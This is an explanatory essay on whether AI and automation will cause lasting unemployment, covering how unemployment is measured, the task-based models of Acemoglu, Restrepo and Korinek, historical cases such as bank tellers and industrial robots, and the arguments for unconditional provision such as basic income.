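# Automation, unemployment and the case for unconditional provision of basic necessities

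## Unemployment, automation and unconditional provision: the basic concepts

Unconditional provision is support, in cash or in kind, that people receive without having to work or look for work. Thomas Paine proposed an early version in the 1790s, when he wanted to tax inheritances and give money to young people who started out with nothing. A common modern argument for unconditional provision is that automation will leave many people without paid work through no fault of their own, so they should not have to earn the basic necessities. A second argument, with Marxist roots, often accompanies the first. The claim is that capitalist economies depend on a pool of unemployed workers whatever the state of technology, so some people will be out of work however hard everyone tries to find it.

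Andrew Yang based his campaign for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination in the United States on the threat of automation. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) recounts his forecast that technology would put one in three American workers out of work within 12 years. He proposed paying every adult $1,000 a month. In *Automation and the Future of Work*, Aaron Benanav, a critic of such arguments, summarizes them in four propositions: machines are already displacing workers; a largely automated society is close; automation ought to free people from toil but will be a nightmare where most people must work to live; and only a universal basic income can prevent the catastrophe. As he words it, the last proposition is a very strong claim because it rules out every other remedy.

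Written out with a premise that its supporters often leave unspoken (the fourth), the whole chain looks like this:

1. Automation will leave many people without paid work, and for longer than a few months.
2. These people will not be at fault.
3. Capitalist economies depend on a pool of unemployed workers in any case.
4. Nobody should go without basic necessities through no fault of their own.
5. So everyone should receive an income, or essential services, whether or not they work.

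Claims 1 and 3 are factual, though 1 is a forecast. Claim 4 is moral. Claim 2 is partly factual and partly moral. Whether a clerk lost her job to software or to her own lateness is a question of fact, but whether she is to blame for refusing a job 300 kilometres away is a moral question. Claim 5 is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other four. They concern blameless people, so a benefit limited to blameless people would satisfy them. To reach claim 5, a supporter has to add a further premise, such as the practical view that no office can identify the blameless without wrongly turning many of them away, or the moral view that society owes the necessities to everyone, including the idle. The moral view supports claim 5 without any argument from automation or Marx.

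### Counting the unemployed

Statisticians count people as unemployed if they are without paid work, available for it and looking for it, which is narrower than the everyday sense of not having a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, which sets out the rules for the main US household survey, defines looking as taking at least one active step in the past four weeks, such as sending an application or asking a friend for leads. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled count as unemployed even if they are not looking. The employed are those who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, plus some smaller groups such as people on holiday from a job. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force, and everyone else is outside it.

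Take an invented town of 1,000 adults. Of these, 600 have jobs, 50 have none but are looking, and 350 are neither working nor looking: students, pensioners, parents at home, people too ill to work. The labour force is 650. Three measures follow:

- The unemployment rate is the unemployed as a share of the labour force: 50 ÷ 650, or 7.7%.
- The participation rate is the labour force as a share of all adults: 650 ÷ 1,000, or 65%.
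- The employment-population ratio is the employed as a share of all adults: 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%.

Suppose that 20 of the 50 unemployed people stop looking for work. The town then has 30 unemployed people in a labour force of 630, so its unemployment rate falls to 4.8% even though no employer has hired anyone. The employment-population ratio is still 60%, but the participation rate has dropped to 63%, which shows that the unemployment rate fell because people left the labour force. Conversely, when prospects improve and people start searching again, the unemployment rate can rise although nobody has lost a job.

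The Bureau publishes wider measures that include some people the official rate does not count as unemployed. If the 20 want a job, are available, searched within the past year and stopped because they thought there was no work for them, they are "discouraged workers". U-4 adds them to both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 50 ÷ 650 and brings the town's rate back to 7.7%. U-6, the broadest measure, also includes people who work part time only because they cannot get full-time work. If 30 of the town's 600 workers were in that position, U-6 would be 80 ÷ 650, or 12.3%, about two and a half times the official rate.

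The official unemployment rate does not capture some effects of automation. One paid hour is enough to count as employed, so a machine that halves people's hours without ending their jobs does not change the rate. Training does not count as an active job search, so a bookkeeper who loses her job and spends three months learning another trade, without applying for any jobs, is classed as outside the labour force for those months rather than unemployed.

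The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases the official unemployment rate on interviews with about 60,000 households a month. Interviewers ask people what they did and when, never whether they are unemployed, and the Bureau classifies the answers by rule. Benefit records, which people sometimes assume are the source, would miss many of the unemployed. According to the Bureau's *How the Government Measures Unemployment*, some people are still jobless when their benefits run out, and many more are ineligible or never apply.

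### Losing a job and staying without one

Economists usually divide unemployment into three types. Frictional unemployment occurs while people who are between jobs or entering the labour market look for a suitable post. Cyclical unemployment comes with recessions, when customers buy less and firms lay people off or stop hiring. Structural unemployment persists outside recessions, because there are too few jobs or the jobs do not fit the people seeking them.

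The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Unemployment* gives rough durations for each type of unemployment: under a month for frictional, one to twelve months for cyclical, and often more than twelve for structural. It lists automation among the structural causes and treats structural unemployment purely as a mismatch of skills or location, which training or moving could in principle fix. Claim 1 is often the stronger claim that there are too few jobs, in which case retraining only changes who gets them.

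The three types of unemployment overlap, and the Reserve Bank acknowledges that nobody can measure them directly. Cyclical unemployment can become structural when people who lose work in a recession stay unemployed so long that their skills decay or employers think less of them. A survey of the invented town could therefore establish that 50 people are unemployed and how long each has been looking for work, but not how many are unemployed because of automation.

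Discussions of job losses pay too little attention to how long people stay unemployed. Suppose ten people in the town lose their jobs every month. If each finds another after two months, about 20 are unemployed at any one time, or 3% of the labour force of 650. If each takes six months, about 60 are unemployed, or 9%, even though the number of layoffs is the same. Automation can therefore raise unemployment by causing more job losses or by lengthening the time people take to find new work, and a count of layoffs measures only the job losses.

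The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that 7.4 million people aged 20 and over lost or left a job in 2023–25 because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. Of the 3.3 million who had held the job for at least three years, 66.1% were back in work in January 2026, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% had left the labour force. Nearly half of those still without work were therefore not counted as unemployed, although some of them will have retired by choice. Among full-time employees who had found full-time work again and reported their old pay, only about 49% were earning at least as much as before.

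These figures are limited as evidence about claim 1. Some people in the survey had lost their jobs only weeks earlier, so not all of the jobless third were unable to find new work. The most common reason for job loss was "position abolished", at 44.4%, but an employer may abolish a position because of software, a merger or a bad year, and the published figures do not distinguish between these causes. The survey also covers only people who had lost a job. If a graduate cannot find work because a firm now gives its junior tasks to an AI system, the monthly statistics count the graduate as a "new entrant", but the displacement figures do not include them.

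### Tasks and jobs

Automation means machines taking over tasks that people did. A job is "a set of tasks and duties" that one person performs for a single economic unit, such as a firm, according to the International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013), the international standard for such statistics. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarises the model that many economists now use, in which a firm compares the cost of giving each task to a worker or to a machine and picks the cheaper. As machines improve or get cheaper, firms give them more tasks. For example, AI systems now handle customer enquiries that human agents used to answer.

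But firms usually hire people for whole jobs, which are bundles of tasks. Garicano, Li and Wu write in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets "price jobs, not tasks", so the effect of AI on an occupation depends on how costly it is to break up the bundle. AI can take over one task and leave a narrower job if the tasks are easy to separate, but when they are hard to separate, the job can continue even without a central task. A summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace radiologists, yet the specialty is among the best paid and is hiring at record levels, because radiologists also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide the hard cases. According to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), firms may redraw jobs even when no task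 is fully automated, because AI changes the cost of coordinating tasks and passing the necessary context between them.

Automation's effect on employment and pay in an occupation also depends on which tasks are left for workers. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two American occupations that had many routine tasks and that computers changed heavily. Accounting clerks' routine tasks were mostly the easier ones, such as basic bookkeeping, so computers left them with problem-solving that needs training. For stock and inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million,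 and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson argue that when automation removes a job's easy tasks, fewer people qualify for the remaining work, and those who do can command higher pay. If it removes the expert tasks instead, almost anyone can enter and pay drops. They acknowledge another possible explanation for the decline in accounting clerks, which is that more productive clerks met all the demand there was. Under either explanation, a list of the tasks that AI can perform does not predict how many jobs will disappear. Bundling tasks together protects a job only as long as some of those tasks still need a person.

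### Five kinds of support

Policies for people without enough income differ most in their conditionality, meaning how far support depends on behaviour, usually looking for or accepting work. The table shows each policy in its standard form, but real schemes vary a good deal, especially those in the third and fourth rows.

| Policy | Who receives it | In what form | On what conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
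| Universal basic income (UBI) | Every individual, rich or poor | Regular cash | None |
| Universal basic services (UBS) | Everyone who needs the service | Essentials such as health care, housing, transport and internet access, free or cheap | No work requirement |
| Means-tested benefits | People or households with low income, and often low savings | Usually cash, less as earnings rise | Proof of low means; often job search too |
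| Unemployment insurance | People who have lost a job and have a sufficient work record | Cash for a limited time | Past work, and usually job search |
| Job guarantee | Anyone who wants a job | A public job with a wage | Doing the work |

The UBI row uses the definition in *About basic income*, from the international network BIEN, which requires the payment to be periodic, in cash, individual, universal and unconditional. Many schemes called UBI lack one of these five features. The IMF's *What is universal basic income* (2018) mentions payments to a selected group of unemployed people in Finland and to randomly chosen households in California. The Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income* calls unconditional cash for a targeted group "guaranteed income". The difference affects what a trial can prove, because paying a few hundred people does not change wages or taxes across a whole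 town.

A means-tested payment differs from a UBI even when no one has to look for work. An explainer from the London School of Economics (LSE) describes a trial that paid a single person up to $16,989 a year, minus half of their earnings. Someone earning $10,000 would have received $11,989, and someone earning $33,978 would have received nothing. Couples received less than two single people. Under a UBI, neither earnings nor living arrangements would affect the payment, although the tax system might well take some of it back.

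UBS is unconditional in that nobody has to work for it, but it is "universal" in a looser sense, because not everyone would receive the same things. *Social prosperity for the future* (Portes, Reed and Percy, 2017) lists seven services for the United Kingdom: health care, education, legal services and democracy, shelter, food, transport and information. Everyone would get free bus travel and basic internet access, while rent-free homes would go to people by need, and meals to the 8% of households that struggle to afford food.

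The policies also affect the unemployment rate differently. Under the international standard, people who work for pay in an employment programme count as employed. If all 30 of the remaining jobseekers in the town took up a job guarantee, the town's unemployment rate would be zero by definition. People who must work to keep a benefit do not count as employed, even if they do the same work. A UBI would not reclassify anyone, so the rate would change only if people changed what they did.

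Every link in the chain is disputed. Some economists hold that new work replaces the work machines take over, while others expect automation to cause lasting unemployment. Marxists argue that employers need a "reserve army" of the unemployed, while some of their opponents attribute unemployment to the choices of the unemployed. Those who want to support people without work disagree over whether to use a UBI, UBS, guaranteed jobs, better insurance or shares in income-producing assets. Much of this disagreement is moral, but three of the disputes are factual: whether AI is causing lasting unemployment, whether people work less when income is unconditional, and whether a state could pay for such provision and sustain it.

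## The view that new work replaces automated work

In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission to examine the fear that American productivity was rising too fast for the demand for labour to keep up. As Autor recounts in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), it concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Economists who agree accept that machines destroy particular jobs and that some people never find another as good. But they deny the strong form of claim 1, that automation leaves a permanent surplus of people for whom there is no work. This view is compatible with supporting people who lose their jobs. According to a 1966 newspaper report, the commission also recommended a guaranteed minimum income for every family and government jobs for people who could not get work elsewhere.

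Much of the case for this view rests on the twentieth century. In 1900, 41% of American workers were in agriculture, and by 2000 only 2% were, mostly because of tractors and other technology. Yet the share of the population in paid work rose over the century, even as millions of women entered the labour market, and the unemployment rate did not rise in the long run. Whether the same will happen with AI depends on why the descendants of those farm workers found jobs and whether those reasons still apply.

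### The lump of labour fallacy

The lump of labour fallacy is the assumption that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work a machine does is lost to people. In *3 myths about the future of work (and why they're not true)*, the economist Daniel Susskind describes a worker who felt guilty when a machine let him make more washers, because he thought he was taking work from his friends. He overlooked that cheaper washers sell in larger numbers, and that people who spend less on washers have money left for other things, which somebody has to make.

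The lump of labour fallacy is a good objection to anyone who argues directly from "a machine now does this" to "there is less for people to do", but it does not show that people will do the extra work. Susskind accepts that technology increases the total amount of work but denies that the increase must go to humans. In an interview with HRM Online, he calls the belief that it must the "lump of labour fallacy fallacy". His example is satellite navigation, which makes human drivers better at their jobs today but would only make driverless cars more efficient once software does the driving. A forecaster who expects machines to do the additional work as well has not assumed that the amount of work is fixed. The objection also does not establish anything about pay, or about how many years a displaced worker might wait for new work.

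### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo supplied the standard account of when new work makes up for automation, in a model they published in 2018 and developed in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a range of tasks, where machines do some and people do the rest. In a simple version, workers' share of national income equals their share of the tasks, and the average wage is that share multiplied by output per worker.

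In a hypothetical economy, people do 70% of the tasks and output per worker is $100,000, so the average wage is $70,000. Machines then take over a further 10% of all tasks. The table shows the three effects added one at a time.

| | Labour's share | Output per worker | Average wage | Change from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | $100,000 | $70,000 | |
| Displacement effect | 0.60 | $100,000 | $60,000 | −14.3% |
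| Productivity effect added | 0.60 | $110,000 | $66,000 | −5.7% |
| Reinstatement effect added | 0.66 | $110,000 | $72,600 | +3.7% |

The displacement effect is the loss of demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. In this example, workers lose a seventh of their tasks. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because automation lowers costs, output rises, and firms need more labour in the tasks that remain. Restoring the old average wage would take a 16.7% rise in output, since $70,000 divided by labour's reduced share of 0.60 is $116,667, so a 10% rise is not enough. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks that people do better than machines. If these bring labour's share back to 0.66, the average wage ends higher than it began, although people still do a smaller share of the tasks than before.

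The example holds employment fixed, so only the wage adjusts. In practice, a minimum wage may stop pay from falling, or workers may refuse to work below their reservation wage, the lowest wage they will accept. Employers then cut jobs instead of wages.

The size of the productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) multiply the productivity term in their equations by the cost saving from using robots. A machine that does a task for 2% less than a worker displaces the worker just as completely as one that does it for 80% less, but it saves the firm almost nothing, which leaves little room for lower prices and more sales. Workers as a group can therefore lose more from a machine that saves a little than from one that saves a lot.

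The optimistic case also has to explain why new tasks would keep appearing, since it depends on them. In the 2018 version of the model, automation makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which makes inventing new uses for labour more profitable, so the economy tends to correct itself. But the correction starts from lower wages, and in the model it need not be quick or complete. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not think the effects have balanced lately. They attribute the slower growth of American employment over the three decades before their 2019 article to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

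### How much more customers buy

Whether automation adds or removes jobs in an industry depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses a simple model in which employment equals the quantity sold divided by output per worker, and competition makes the price fall in proportion as output per worker rises. A 1% rise in output per worker then changes employment by a percentage equal to the elasticity minus one.

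Suppose weavers learn to make twice as much cloth per hour and the price halves. If the price elasticity of demand is 2, customers buy four times as much cloth and the industry needs twice as many weavers. If it is 0.5, they buy only 41% more and the industry needs 29% fewer weavers.

Employment in American cotton mills grew and then fell as the work was automated. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and the mills kept hiring. Bessen argues that cloth had been too expensive for most of its possible uses, so people bought much more of it each time the price fell. Once they had most of the cloth they wanted, further price cuts increased sales only slightly. Production jobs in the main branch of the industry fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment also grew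 and then fell, from over 500,000 production workers to 100,000. Imports account for some of these losses, particularly since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

Total demand can keep growing after demand for one industry's product levels off, because customers can spend the money they save on other things. Autor gives the example of the car, which put stable hands and blacksmiths out of work but created demand for motels and fast food. He also calculates that an American in 2015 could have had the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Few chose to, so people's wants had grown along with their incomes. Total employment therefore depends less on the elasticity of demand for any one product than on whether people keep spending and whether enough of what they buy takes human labour to produce.

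With AI, that last condition is the most doubtful. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) explores it by simulating a labour market of 300 people and 25 firms, in which AI systems apply for jobs. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, open new positions when they expect them to be profitable, and dismiss a person when an AI system would save more than the cost of firing. With AI at 70% of the human wage and a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment was 7.2 percentage points higher than in matching runs without AI. The difference fell to 4.1 points at an elasticity of 2, 0.7 at 4, and 0.3 at 8, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI held about a third of the jobs at the end in all four cases, but when demand was elastic enough, firms created enough additional positions for people to keep nearly all of their jobs.

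Every elasticity in that list is above 1, where Bessen's formula would predict more jobs for people. Fofanah's results differ because Bessen's machines make workers more productive, whereas Fofanah's AI systems compete with people for the new openings as well as the old ones. Fofanah also found that a higher price for AI made unemployment worse. In an extreme case of the mediocre machine, where an AI system cost the same as a person, firms dismissed nobody but expanded less, and AI still filled many of the openings, so unemployment rose by 9.2 points.

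Fofanah states that the simulation does not provide numerical estimates for real labour markets. Wages are fixed, so people cannot keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. AI ability is a single score, so the simulation cannot represent tasks that people do relatively well. The supply of AI applicants is unlimited. In the main version, about 32% of the simulated people are unemployed after AI enters, most of them for reasons unrelated to AI. The ranking of the four cases is therefore more informative than any of the percentages.

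### What happened to workers in the past

Bank tellers are the best-known example of a job that survived automation. The number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, but the number of tellers grew from 500,000 in 1980 to around 550,000 in 2010. Autor, drawing on Bessen's research, gives two reasons. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Between 1988 and 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers, but the number of urban branches grew by over 40%. The remaining tellers also spent less time counting money and more time selling loans and credit cards. The example is weaker than it looks because deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, tellers shrank as a share of all workers, and the figures end before banking by phone became common. Autor warns against treating it as typical.

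*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940 to the Census Bureau's index of occupations. Clerks use the index, which lists about 30,000 titles, to classify what people write on their census forms. "Airplane designer" was added in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "technician, wind turbine" in 2010. The Bureau does not publish how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that if 40% of the titles within an occupation are new, 40% of its workers are doing new work. They call the results approximate. The 60% is a share of people who have jobs, so a country with high unemployment could have the same figure.

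To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They separated inventions that automate workers' tasks, as a mail-sorting machine does, from those that improve or extend what an occupation produces, as more efficient solar panels do for solar electricians. New job titles appeared and employment grew where there were many inventions of the second kind, while automating inventions brought no new titles and reduced employment. So the popular claim that automation itself creates the replacement jobs is wrong at the level of the occupation. The new jobs come from other inventions and from growing demand, and no mechanism ensures that they appear as fast as automation removes old ones. Autor and colleagues find signs that automation has cut the demand for labour more strongly since 1980, while the boost from the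 other inventions has not grown, but they consider their measures too rough to settle the question.

Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since then it has mainly been in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. Workers without a college education who would once have moved from one middle-paid job to another have increasingly found new work in lower-paid personal care and health services.

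Industrial robots are the clearest case in which automation displaced more work than it created. American firms added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 722 local labour markets by how much of their employment was in industries that were adopting robots, above all car-making. American firms might have bought robots because they were already struggling, so the comparison relies on the pace at which the same industries adopted robots in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered local wages by 0.77% and the local employment-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot.

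Gains elsewhere offset some of that loss, because the whole country buys the cheaper goods. After allowing for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42%. These national figures depend on their model of trade between regions, while the local ones come more directly from the data. They found no such harm from computers or from investment in other equipment, which supports the view that most technology does not reduce employment.

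The affected places did not recover quickly either. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, each additional robot per thousand workers was still associated with a 0.25-point lower employment-population ratio, and the wage loss had grown to 1.13%. Jobs also disappeared in construction, shops and personal services, because people who lose factory wages spend less nearby. Recovery faced a further obstacle, as Autor and colleagues found that occupations that lost customers to Chinese imports later generated fewer new job titles. According to MIT News, later research co-written by Acemoglu found that since 1987 automation had taken jobs from lower-skilled workers without creating an equivalent number of openings.

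None of this amounts to a permanent national surplus of workers. But a welder in Detroit, the local labour market most exposed to robots, could lose a job at 45 and reach retirement before the area recovered. Bessen does not expect automation to cause mass unemployment, but he warns in *Automation and Jobs* (2019) of disruptive moves into new industries that need different skills.

### Comparative advantage and what it requires

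Ryan Bourne, an economic policy specialist at the libertarian Cato Institute, applied the view to AI in a debate about basic income that the news site Semafor published in April 2026. He granted that AI was already displacing some tasks and reducing entry-level hiring in some industries. But "comparative advantage doesn't disappear because AI gets better", he wrote in *Debatable* (2026). He argued that as machines do more of some tasks, people will shift to other jobs and new industries will emerge. He called predictions of mass unemployment speculative, and a basic income a costly answer to a problem nobody had yet seen.

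Comparative advantage is an idea from trade theory, and Bourne does not explain how it works here. Imagine an AI system that can use an hour of computing to draft 100 contracts or 20 care plans for hospital patients. A person can draft two contracts or one care plan in an hour. Each care plan the AI system writes uses computing that could have produced five contracts, while the person gives up only two contracts to write a care plan. If the person spends an hour on a care plan instead of contracts, and the AI system writes one care plan fewer, together they produce the same number of care plans and three more contracts. The person can therefore do useful work even though the AI system is much better at both tasks.

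In this example, a hospital will not pay a person more for a care plan than the cost of the three minutes of computing that could produce it instead. If an hour of computing costs $400, the person can earn up to $20 an hour. If the cost falls to $20, the limit falls to $1. Comparative advantage guarantees that labour has a use as long as computing is scarce, but not that it will earn a wage anyone could live on. Autor acknowledges that no economic law ensures that every adult can earn a living from "sound mind and good character".

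This view would be wrong if machines could do every task at negligible cost, so its supporters must assume that AI will remain limited or expensive to run, at least for enough of the things people want to buy. In 2015 Autor expected computers to take over routine tasks and make human problem-solving, adaptability and creativity more valuable. AI systems now do a good deal of problem-solving themselves, so supporters need a newer account of which tasks will stay with people, such as those where customers want a human or the law requires one.

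People who hold this view must also assume that firms across the economy cannot too easily substitute AI for labour. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) presents a model in which better AI raises wages unless the ease of substitution exceeds a threshold, which Yango places well above standard empirical estimates. This gives the assumption some support, but such estimates can only reflect technology that firms have already used, and the dispute is about whether future AI will resemble it.

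The last assumption is that work changes slowly enough for people to move into the new jobs. *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026) explains that people can miss out on available jobs because they lack the skills, live in the wrong place or refuse work that does not fit their identity. American agriculture's share of the workforce fell by about 0.4 percentage points a year over the twentieth century, slowly enough for much of the change to happen between generations, as farmers' children took other jobs. If AI caused a shift of that size in ten years, most of the people changing occupation would be in the middle of their careers.

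## The view that automation will leave lasting joblessness

The economist David Ricardo believed for years that machinery benefited every class. He withdrew that opinion in 1821, in a chapter added to the third edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his example, a capitalist who spends £13,000 on wages has half his workers spend a year building a machine. Afterwards he makes the same profit but has only £5,500 left for wages, so more than half of his workers are redundant. Ricardo thought the damage would usually be smaller, because firms adopt machines gradually and pay for them largely out of new savings.

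John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren". He meant the joblessness that follows when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. His essay gives little support to the view that such unemployment will last, because he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected it to give way to a working week of about 15 hours.

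Wassily Leontief was more pessimistic. In the early 1980s he compared workers with farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then eliminated. The comparison is weak as long as people can move to work that machines cannot do, as farmers' children did, but it becomes much stronger if AI can do every task.

### The machine-cost ceiling on wages

The cost of using a machine limits what a person can earn for the same task. If a machine can do an hour of a clerk's work for $3, contracts, installation time and employers' caution may protect her $20 hourly wage for a few years, but eventually rivals who use the machine will undercut any employer who pays much more than $3.

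A ceiling on pay for one task does not limit what a person can earn if she can switch to tasks that machines cannot do. If AI can do all of them, every task has a ceiling, and she can earn no more than the highest one. If it costs $3 to replace an hour of filing with a machine and $12 to replace an hour of childcare, her best option is childcare, which pays at most $12 an hour.

The ceiling lowers wages before it removes jobs. An employer has no reason to dismiss a clerk who accepts $3 an hour. Joblessness appears when something stops wages from falling that far:

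- A legal minimum wage. The US federal minimum is $7.25, so an employer may not hire the clerk at $3 and would lose money by hiring her at $7.25.
- Her reservation wage. She may prefer to look after her own family, study or live on savings.
- The cost of living. Someone who cannot pay for food, rent and the bus on $3 an hour cannot keep doing the job for long, however willing she is.

The unemployment rate would include these people only while they kept looking for work. If a government abolished the minimum wage, some of them could also find jobs, but at very low pay. Claim 1, that automation will leave many people without paid work, could therefore be false even if many people still could not afford the necessities.

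If the same machines also cut most prices by 90%, the clerk could buy as much of those goods with $3 as she once could with $30. Rent is an exception, because machines cannot make more land where people want to live.

### What happens to pay as machines approach every task

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models a transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. It divides work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading a facial expression, which differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. The model assumes that machines can do every task that needs up to a certain amount of computing, and that this limit rises over time.

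This way of dividing up work challenges the hope that new tasks will replace the old ones. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs only recombine small tasks that already existed. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what output one wants, writing an instruction, reading the result and judging whether to try again, all of which people did long before generative AI. A machine that can do all the small tasks could do any new job as soon as somebody invents it.

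In the model, automation first raises wages, because machines increase output while people remain scarce in the tasks that only they can do. Later, wages fall because too many workers crowd into too few of these tasks. Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks exceeds capital's share of capital and labour combined. With equal amounts of the two, that happens at 50% automation, and with ten times as much capital as labour, at 91%. In an example with the latter ratio, wages climb steeply until machines do about 83% of the tasks and then drop by about 85%. Investment in more machines delays the fall, so Korinek and Suh describe the outcome as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

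They simulated four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and some tasks always remain | They rise indefinitely, while output grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task after 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
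| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task after 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | They collapse early and start growing again around year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years are inputs that Korinek and Suh took from a range Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The model's results are that the collapse comes before machines can do everything, and that it need not be permanent if there are some tasks they can never do. Everyone in the model works at whatever wage the market offers, so the model predicts joblessness only when combined with one of the three floors above.

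In the simulations, the wage "collapse" is a fall of 64%, from the roughly 1.40 units of output implied by the starting values to 0.50. Workers in the model would also earn 0.50 if machines did no work, so the collapse removes the gains that earlier automation brought them. Meanwhile, the economy grows by 18% a year.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a conclusion that sounds more cheerful. (He discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) He assumes that AI can eventually do all work with a finite amount of computing and that the supply of computing keeps growing. In the long run, a person's wage is then at most the value of the computing needed to replace her. This is the machine-cost ceiling again, and it stays above zero because computing still has some value.

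In Restrepo's model, the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers, collapses. Suppose all human work is worth 100 units of computing and the economy also has 100 units of computing. Workers then receive half of all income. If the economy's computing grows to 9,900 units, they receive 1%, even though their pay has not changed. Restrepo calculates that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, since people could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to.

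Restrepo's guarantee is weaker than it looks because it compares the AGI economy with one that has no computing, rather than with today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their published reply *Discussion*, consider it unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. Korinek and Suh's simulations show how workers could lose. The wage after full automation equals the wage without any machines, as Restrepo's guarantee allows, but is 64% below where it started.

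How fast wages fall, if they do, depends on what holds automation back. If the constraint is computing power, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually as workers move between tasks. If the constraint is knowing how to automate a task, wages can change abruptly. When AI becomes able to do the last task that only a certain profession could do, pay in that profession drops at once, because its members have no better work to move to.

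Neither model covers who pays for the machines. Part of the money comes from workers' savings, so automation that cuts wages could leave too little to fund more automation. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "breakaway" as the point at which savings from capital and AI income alone can finance further automation. After that, falling wages no longer slow automation by causing a shortage of savings. An economy could reach breakaway while people still do many of its tasks.

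Edhan and Hellman also derive a condition under which labour income vanishes as machines come to do nearly all tasks. Suppose the share of tasks that need a person shrinks by 10% a year. If AI adds 6% a year to labour income by making people in those tasks more productive, and growth in other inputs adds 2%, total labour income shrinks by about 2% a year, towards zero. If the two gains together matched the 10%, labour income would not collapse, however few tasks were left. The condition cannot be used to predict when a collapse would happen, because nobody knows what the three rates will be.

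Edhan and Hellman's most surprising result is that average pay in the remaining jobs can rise even as jobs disappear and total labour income falls. A job needs a person as long as at least one of its core tasks does. If machines can do 90% of all tasks and each job has five core tasks spread at random, 41% of jobs still need someone, but at 99% only 5% do. Close to full automation, the number of jobs falls at the same rate as the number of human tasks. In the example above, jobs disappear at 10% a year while total labour income falls by only 2%, so average pay per remaining job rises by about 8% a year. Rising pay among people who still have jobs would therefore not be evidence against lasting joblessness. Edhan and Hellman do not explain what would stop displaced people from competing for those jobs and driving the pay down.

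### Comparative advantage, scarce computing and human service

Comparative advantage implies that people would still have something useful to do, as the example of contracts and care plans showed. Restrepo explains why it would not leave any essential work to humans alone for long, although many people take it to mean that humans and AI would each specialise. If AI did half of the essential work and people did the other half, AI's half would keep growing while the human half stayed the same size, until the shortage of human work held up the whole economy. It would then be profitable to use AI for that work as well. Similarly, in trade theory, a very large country often makes both goods itself and so sets the prices at which a small country can sell.

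In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the idea that humans would be to AGI what ants are to humans. Some people argue that we would have reason to trade with ants if we could, because our time is valuable. That may be right, but an ant would earn only what its work saved us.

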